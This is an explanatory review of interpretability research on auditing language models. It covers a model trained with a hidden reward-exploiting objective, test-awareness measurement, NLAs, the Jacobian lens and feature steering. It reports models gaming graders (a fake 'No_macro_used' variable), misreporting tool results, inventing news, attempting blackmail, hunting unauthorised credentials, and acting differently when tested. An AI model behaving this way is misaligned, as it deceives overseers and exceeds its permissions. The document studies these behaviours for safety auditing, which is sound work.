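Researchers also used the method to study how Claude checks facts. When Claude was asked whether a banana is a given colour, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour was right, and others if it was wrong. The model did not appear to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question, as one might guess. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check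 whether 18 + 5 = 23.

This version has its own drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer and connected only neighbouring layers. The steps through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so the explanation is more specific to the prompt. The scores also don't fully explain where a head attends, because its attention to one token also depends on the other earlier tokens.

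Work in 2026 has looked for more general descriptions of what attention heads do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), splits the space in which a head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts. *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), examines what individual heads do across a wide range of text. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku did three unrelated things: it connected the two tokens that make up a year, connected the pieces of long words, and helped measure the width of a line. When the researchers tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although individual examples had suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999.

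Luger and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP blocks. Existing methods can split one behaviour into many features. Even an attention head with a single function may compare tokens along dozens of dimensions at once, and researchers have little experience interpreting anything so complex.

### Automation and larger models

Software now automates much of the work of producing a graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for open-weight models. The library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) can find and display circuits and run interventions on them. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode wrote a joint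 post on circuit tracing.

Interpreting the graphs has been harder to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering related features, but no automatic method worked for all the groupings they needed. AI agents like those Goodfire used to describe neurons could take over some of this work. They would still depend on the graph, so they could not recover a step that the graph replaced with an error term.

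### Why single-prompt graphs do not add up

The error terms and attention patterns in an attribution graph are specific to one prompt, so a thousand graphs would explain at most a thousand prompts. Elhage and colleagues hoped for safety claims that cover every input, and those claims require connections that stay the same across all prompts.

Features provide a natural candidate. An earlier feature writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, so part of their connection is a fixed number called a virtual weight:

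Vₛₜ = dₛ · eₜ

Here dₛ is the direction that feature s writes, and eₜ is the direction that feature t reads. For a cross-layer feature, dₛ is the sum of the directions it writes before t reads the residual stream. Millions of features share this stream, which has far fewer dimensions, so nearly all overlap a little. Many virtual weights are therefore interference weights, which look like functional connections but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

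*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the toy model of superposition to show that a network's weights can be in superposition, as its features can. The network's task is to copy each feature from input to output, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. The actual connections are the entries of WᵀW. When the network represents five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, there are 25 connections. The five that connect a feature to itself have the correct value of 1, but ten others are 0.31 and ten are −0.81, when all twenty should be 0. These unwanted connections arise because the network has to pass five features through two dimensions. A better dictionary could not remove them, because the researchers invented the features and already know them exactly.

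The same thing happens in language models. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to apparently unrelated features. More of the top connections made sense after they adjusted each weight for how strongly the two features were active together. However, this adjustment misses cases where one feature always prevents another from activating, because the two are never active together and their connection gets a score of zero.

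Virtual weights were easier to interpret within a narrow task. When the researchers kept only features active on addition problems, they could make sense of most of the connections. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for answers ending in 5.

### Interference in a one-layer model

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues identified individual interference weights in a trained transformer. The model was very small, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

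In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output connects to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so imperfect features cannot be the cause.

The researchers gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

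½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its token is never plausible when the source is active. With s = 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million is 10,000 times less effective than a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 20%.

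A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove that weight. It is negative for harmful weights, including the one from "IN" to "utions". Helpfulness is a more direct way to identify interference than effectiveness, but for many kinds of weight it takes a lot of computation.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its importance, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, however, helpful and harmful weights were still mixed.

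Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the single-layer model's 331 million weights is still about 50 million. An auditor who spent ten seconds on each weight, eight hours a day, would need about 47 years to read them.

A better score probably wouldn't shorten the list much. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total help would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%.

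Turner and colleagues suspect that researchers need a different set of parts, perhaps with tokens grouped by language or part of speech, so that one connection could replace many. Better features might also help, since their transcoder was imperfect. They expect similar interference between the pieces produced by parameter decomposition, the method Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Weight-sparse models have fewer connections from the start, but they need much more compute.

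It is also unclear whether auditors could safely ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think these weights probably matter less for alignment than useful weights do, but are not fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over ordinary text, so the connection between two features that never occur together in that text scores zero, even though an attacker could write a prompt that activates both features.

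## What do tools that read a model's internals reveal about unwanted behaviour?

Auditors usually ask narrower questions than how a whole model works, such as whether it has a goal its developers did not intend, or whether it behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested. Researchers have tried several kinds of tools on these questions since 2025, and the most useful so far have not depended on separating a model's features.

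### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of an "auditing game". They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained. Its training data included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, which are the models that score a language model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model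 to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover that the model was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just that it had a preference for chocolate.

Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and behavioural tests. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. Because the successful teams had several advantages at once, the game could not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

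Later experiments at Anthropic came closer to an answer by using AI agents as the auditors. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data lacked the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment with an autoencoder trained only on general text. The agents found features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models. The autoencoder did not reliably help them succeed. This fits the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet that an autoencoder tends to lack features for concepts rare in its training data.

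### Ordinary probes for known concepts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a different test in the same month. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, a concept that people can define in advance and collect examples of. It compared an ordinary linear probe, which reads the activations directly, with probes that could read only an autoencoder's features.

A probe restricted to one feature could not fit its training examples, while one with about 20 features could but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on kinds of request not in the training set. An ordinary probe applied to the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

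Another likely reason is that an ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, while a feature-based probe is limited to the directions a dictionary learned in order to reconstruct them. If the dictionary has separate features for weapons, fraud and poisons but none for harm in general, a feature-based probe trained on examples of fraud and weapons will miss examples involving poisons.

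Drawing on his team's work, Nanda (2025) thinks in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The practical case for autoencoders therefore rests on their ability to discover things nobody thought to look for. The hidden-objective model was a direct test of that ability, although only on one artificial example, and an autoencoder trained on general text failed it.

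### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input in place of a word's embedding, then ask something like "Does the model believe it is in a test?"

To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know some correct answers. *LatentQA*, a forerunner of this work, proposed a way to generate such activations. In one example from its dataset, the model is instructed to bring up quantum mechanics. Because researchers know the instruction, they can write questions and answers about what the model is doing, and the oracle learns to give those answers from the activations.

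Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name "activation oracle" in December 2025 and trained oracles on a wider mixture of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. They tested whether the oracles could reveal what fine-tuning had added to a model, such as harmful tendencies, even though the oracles had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On four such tasks, their best oracles at least matched earlier methods that use a model's internals.

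The main danger is that the question suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can guess based on what is plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. Asked to explain a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up reason involving memorable brand names. These oracles had a narrow training set, so better ones may make fewer mistakes. But oracles can only learn from questions that researchers know how to answer, which usually exclude the ones that matter most in an audit.

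### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the need for known answers. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a written description of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to produce the original activation, and its attempt is ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error:

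L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A description is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, so nobody has to know what the activation represents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs text, and the reconstruction error cannot pass back through text in the usual way, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error.

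Early versions produced nonsense, because the verbalizer had never received an activation from the middle of a model as input. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They measured progress with the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / V

where V is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best descriptions therefore left out about a fifth of the variance.

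This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers looked for such a code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

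In another test, the researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. Since the edit left the request for an odd number unchanged, this is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using. But the set-up is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

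### False details in the descriptions

NLAs often produce invented details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a specific source that the passage did not mention. The rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training, so more training may not remove them.

The errors follow patterns that help readers somewhat in judging which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme of a passage were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but because this held only on average, it cannot establish whether a particular claim is true.

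These checks all test claims about the text, which people can verify by reading it. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", and there is no comparable way to measure how often those are false. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a likely motive that the activation does not contain. An autoencoder feature or a linear probe is only a weighted sum with a threshold, so it is much less able to add information that is not in the activation.

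NLAs also take a lot of compute. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per activation, means generating 5 million tokens. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### Audits of Claude in 2026

Anthropic used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply began. The message mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The case is convincing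 because this evidence did not come from the NLA.

An example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is weaker evidence. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader and treated the variable as a trick to mislead it. This may well be correct, but anyone who read the script would have suspected the same thing, and the descriptions might likewise be a guess based on the script.

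In one of these investigations, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph built from separated features supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

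Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden objective. They gave AI agents various combinations of tools and had another model grade their reports. Agents with an NLA could find the objective without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found a description that referred to "known reward model biases". The NLA did not help agents find more of the individual biases. It also gave no advantage to agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" led them almost directly to the Oxford paper.

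The NLA's own training text did not mention the Oxford paper, but its two halves started as copies of the model under investigation, so they had already learned about the paper. The verbalizer might have drawn on that knowledge rather than on the activations. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, but it does matter for the claim that the tool reads activations. One could check this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary model and counting how often it still mentioned reward models.

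### Has the model noticed the test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the model's writing, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. To measure this unstated awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader check the NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did.

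On 10 of 16 evaluations, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten it never wrote that it suspected a test. It counted as aware in only two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure of awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations the researchers tried. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction.

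The absolute percentages are unreliable. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The measure can also be too low. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Even tokens right next to the model's written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention a test. The measure is therefore better for comparing tests than for showing that a model has not noticed it is being tested.

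### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret the output of neurons, is a much simpler tool than an NLA. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, researchers average the Jacobians from a thousand texts into a single matrix J, counting effects on the final layer both at the same token and at later ones. To read an activation h, they calculate

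token scores = U × norm(Jh)

where norm rescales the result and U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, rather than whatever it is about to say in this one. The lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so no one has to train a dictionary.

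The paper tests the lens by changing the model's internal activity that the lens reads. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens's output just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

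The researchers also split each concept's representation into two parts: one that a few lens directions could express, and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it alone brought the new word into the top five on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. The lens captures much of what a model can report about itself but leaves out most of the content of the activations. The researchers acknowledge that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not appear in the lens.

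One of the best cases for the lens comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent gave the model false search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up encouraging research news. While it was reading the results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants to manipulate an AI system. From the transcript alone, the model looks as if it was covering up bad news about its developer. The prompt injection explanation does not excuse the invented news, but it would call for a different remedy than a cover-up would.

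The blackmail test is harder to interpret. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. They concluded that the model had behaved well partly because it noticed the test. But removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write those words in its reasoning, and that change alone could lead to a different decision.

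### Words without a clear meaning

A list of words can reveal a topic without revealing the model's attitude to it. In another experiment, the researchers examined four versions of a model from different stages of training that made it cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary requests for code, the lens for the cheating version showed words like "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", while the lens for an untampered version showed almost none. But many of these words also appeared for a version that had read documents about cheating but had not yet learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The words might therefore reflect what a model has read as well as what it is disposed to do.

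The lens also showed signs of the objective in the hidden-objective model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its readings even on unrelated prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a normal version of the model. The researchers chose these two words because they knew the objective. An auditor who did not know it would have seen them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have overlooked them.

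This model has now been a test for most of the tools, though not under identical conditions:

| Tool | What it revealed about the hidden-objective model |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data | Enough for AI agents to find the objective |
| Sparse autoencoder trained on general text | Individual biases |
| NLA for a layer just before the midpoint | The exploitation of reward models, and sometimes the Oxford paper by name |
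| NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through | Individual biases, but not the link to reward models |
| Jacobian lens | The words "reward" and "bias" |
| Logit lens, an older method that applies U directly to h | Neither word |

The two NLA results show that what an auditor finds can depend heavily on the choice of layer. An auditor who used only the later layer would have missed the objective and had no indication of having missed it.

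The Jacobian lens is also limited to single tokens, and its averages are noisy, but these problems may be easier to fix. The paper includes extensions for longer phrases. Anthropic has since described a less noisy version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

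### Why two research groups changed direction

Results like these have influenced what the large research groups work on. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team at Google DeepMind judged autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations in an interpretable form. The team learned more once it tried to use them for something. He now wants researchers to choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on current models that resembles what they will need for more advanced ones. The team still welcomes exploratory work but aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything that such a task can confirm.

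His favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts. He thinks years of reverse-engineering work had contributed almost nothing to this. He also thinks it is too narrow to aim for a complete account that would prove a model free of deception. If a model inserted a security flaw into important monitoring code, for example, its developers would need to know whether it was confused or acting deliberately. That requires strong evidence about one incident rather than a guarantee for every possible input. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the team wants to choose problems on which interpretability researchers have an advantage.

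Lindsey gives similar reasons for the change at Anthropic. AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate several such incidents, including one during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and the investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Models are also shifting towards unwritten reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

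Another reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved tractable. Anthropic is now basing some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team trained the weight-sparse models, defended the original goal in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism is most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be either well-intentioned or scheming. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives the programmer a little information, and together they can mislead, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions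 at once.

Gao also argues that future models may differ greatly from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Testingthewaters similarly points out that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering transformers was to anticipate the safety problems of future models. Gao disputes the claim that progress in this research can't be measured, because researchers can check whether the circuits they find are getting smaller and more faithful to the model.

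Goodfire's attempt to read neurons directly is another effort of this kind. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

So far, the practical record favours the pragmatic side. NLAs and the Jacobian lens have helped explain the behaviour of commercial models, while the smallest and most faithful circuits come from models far too small to be useful. But most of the successes began with a transcript that already looked wrong or a flaw that researchers had planted, so they are weak evidence of how often the tools miss problems that nobody suspects. The tools also depend on what a model can put into words, a weakness that a full account of the mechanism would not have. Fraser-Taliente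 and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it, and they do not know whether an NLA would find it.

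## How does feature editing work, and what has it changed?

Reading a model's activations can suggest why it behaved as it did, but researchers have to change the activations to test that explanation or alter the behaviour. Feature editing does this by raising, lowering or fixing the value of one feature from a learned dictionary while the model runs. The model's weights stay the same, so switching off the edit restores its original behaviour.

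### The arithmetic of an edit

Templeton and colleagues edited features in Claude 3 Sonnet with a procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen and others have since adopted. The model runs as usual up to the layer that the autoencoder was trained on, which gives the activations h. Then:

1. The encoder turns h into feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on.
2. The decoder turns these strengths into a reconstruction ĥ, and the researchers keep the error, e = h − ĥ.
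3. They replace the strength of the chosen feature, fⱼ, with a new value c.
4. The decoder turns the edited strengths into a new reconstruction, ĥ′.
5. They add the error back, and the remaining layers continue from h′ = ĥ′ + e.

They do this at every token.

In an invented example, activations have two dimensions and there are three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1). Suppose the activation h is (2.7, 1.0) and the encoder returns strengths of 2, 1 and 0. The reconstruction is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8), so the error is (0.1, 0.2). Raising the second feature's strength to 5 changes the reconstruction to 2d₁ + 5d₂ = (5.0, 4.0), and adding the error gives the edited activation h′ = (5.1, 4.2).

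There is a shorter way to get the same answer. The feature went up by 4, and h + 4d₂ is also (5.1, 4.2). This always works, because the two reconstructions differ only in feature j:

h′ = ĥ + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ + e = h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

With the error kept, the procedure is therefore the same edit as in the linear picture from the toy model, and the autoencoder supplies only the direction and the measurement of fⱼ. The edit doesn't change whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Without the error, h would be replaced with ĥ even if fⱼ kept its original value, and the results with the GPT-4 dictionary show how much ability a model can lose from that replacement.

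### Fixing, adding and removing

Researchers can set a feature to a fixed value, add a multiple of its direction to the activations, or remove the feature. The table shows how each edit changes the activations at two tokens, one where the feature has a strength of 1 and one where it is inactive.

| Edit | Strength 1 | Strength 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the feature at 5 | Adds 4d | Adds 5d |
| Add 4d | Adds 4d | Adds 4d |
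| Remove the feature (fix it at 0) | Subtracts d | No change |
| Fix the feature at −5 | Subtracts 6d | Subtracts 5d |

Fixing a feature at one value gives it the same strength at every token, whereas adding a direction preserves the differences in strength between tokens. Removing a feature changes nothing at tokens where it is inactive. The encoder never returns a negative strength, but researchers can set one, which pushes the activations in the direction opposite to the feature's.

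Some methods instead remove a whole direction d by subtracting (h · d)d. In the example, h · d₂ is 2.42. The second feature contributes 1, the first contributes 1.2 because it points partly the same way, and the error contributes the remaining 0.22. Erasing the direction would therefore also remove part of the first feature.

Templeton and colleagues measured the strength of each edit in multiples of the highest value the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. They usually had to exceed this maximum to see an interesting effect, and mostly tried multiples between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely. They suspect they had to exceed the maximum because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features normally become active together.

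### Steering vectors and changes to weights

Researchers can make a steering vector without a dictionary of features. They run the model on contrasting examples and subtract one set of activations from the other. To steer the model, they add a multiple of this difference to its activations. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a vector made from two prompts, one calling the assistant "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one calling it an AI having a conversation. Researchers have to choose the concept and write the examples, and the vector also includes anything else that differs between the examples.

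Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but it supplies millions of directions, including some that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues compared features with steering vectors built from one or two examples of each kind. In two of seven cases the vectors worked about as well, and in the other five only the features worked. But the researchers had picked cases where the feature was already known to work, and they expected vectors made from more examples to do better.

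Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, which permanently changes its weights. It can teach the model to respond differently to different inputs without anyone having to find a direction first, but it is hard to tell what else the model has learned. Developers could also build some feature edits into the model, because adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a constant to a layer's output. A constant can't hold a feature at a set value, because the amount to add depends on the feature's current strength.

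### Testing what a feature causes

When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a public version, which stayed online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

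Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The intervention was precise, but its effect on the conversation was not.

Templeton and colleagues also edited features related to safety:

| Feature | Fixed at (multiple of its maximum) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | 3 | The model produced an error message for a correct program |
| Unsafe code | 5 | It wrote code that could overrun the memory set aside for it |
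| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | It planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | It wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |
| AI assistant | −2 | It said it was a person |

One edit made the model more honest. When a user asked the unedited model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers fixed this feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

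These striking results are selected examples of what a feature can do at strengths that rarely or never occur naturally, so they don't show how often the feature has that effect in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues stated that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

Removing a feature is a better test of its normal role, because the edit starts from a strength that the model itself produced. The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and removed features one at a time. The features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" included those for Kobe Bryant, California, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so a researcher reading the most active features would probably have missed it. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's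 activation and the effect of removing it was just 0.12. The researchers admit that they cherry-picked the Bryant example to some extent, and the method found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

Edits can also show that a feature's label is misleading. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a transcript in which the model searched a computer's running processes for login credentials it had not been given. Lowering a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, and the model went back to ordinary ways of doing the task. Contrary to what one might expect from the label, raising the feature moderately also reduced the searching, because the model more often judged the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase led to more misbehaviour, and a larger one led to refusal.

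Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations. Making the action more salient can encourage it, while stronger connotations can lead the model to refuse. No one could have predicted this from the feature's label alone. The researchers also found that a feature's effects often changed during the later stages of training, so developers may need to repeat such tests for each new version of a model.

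### A feature behind broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice. A version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

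The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of the misalignment with an autoencoder that had 2.1 million features and was trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. They limited the strength of each edit so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

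The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it, which makes their other behaviour more likely too.

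This is stronger evidence than a single example like the bridge, because the edits worked in both directions, across several fine-tuned models, and with a measured limit on incoherence. Different features also caused different kinds of misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

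The toxic persona feature also served as a warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. However, the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that triggered it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. Someone would have had to recognise these features as a problem, but 100 features are few enough to read through.

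*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same approach to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It raises candidate features in well-behaved models and lowers them in misaligned ones, with the same 10% limit on incoherence. Because the dictionaries for these models are public, outside researchers can check the results, which they cannot do for GPT-4o.

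### Stress-testing a model before release

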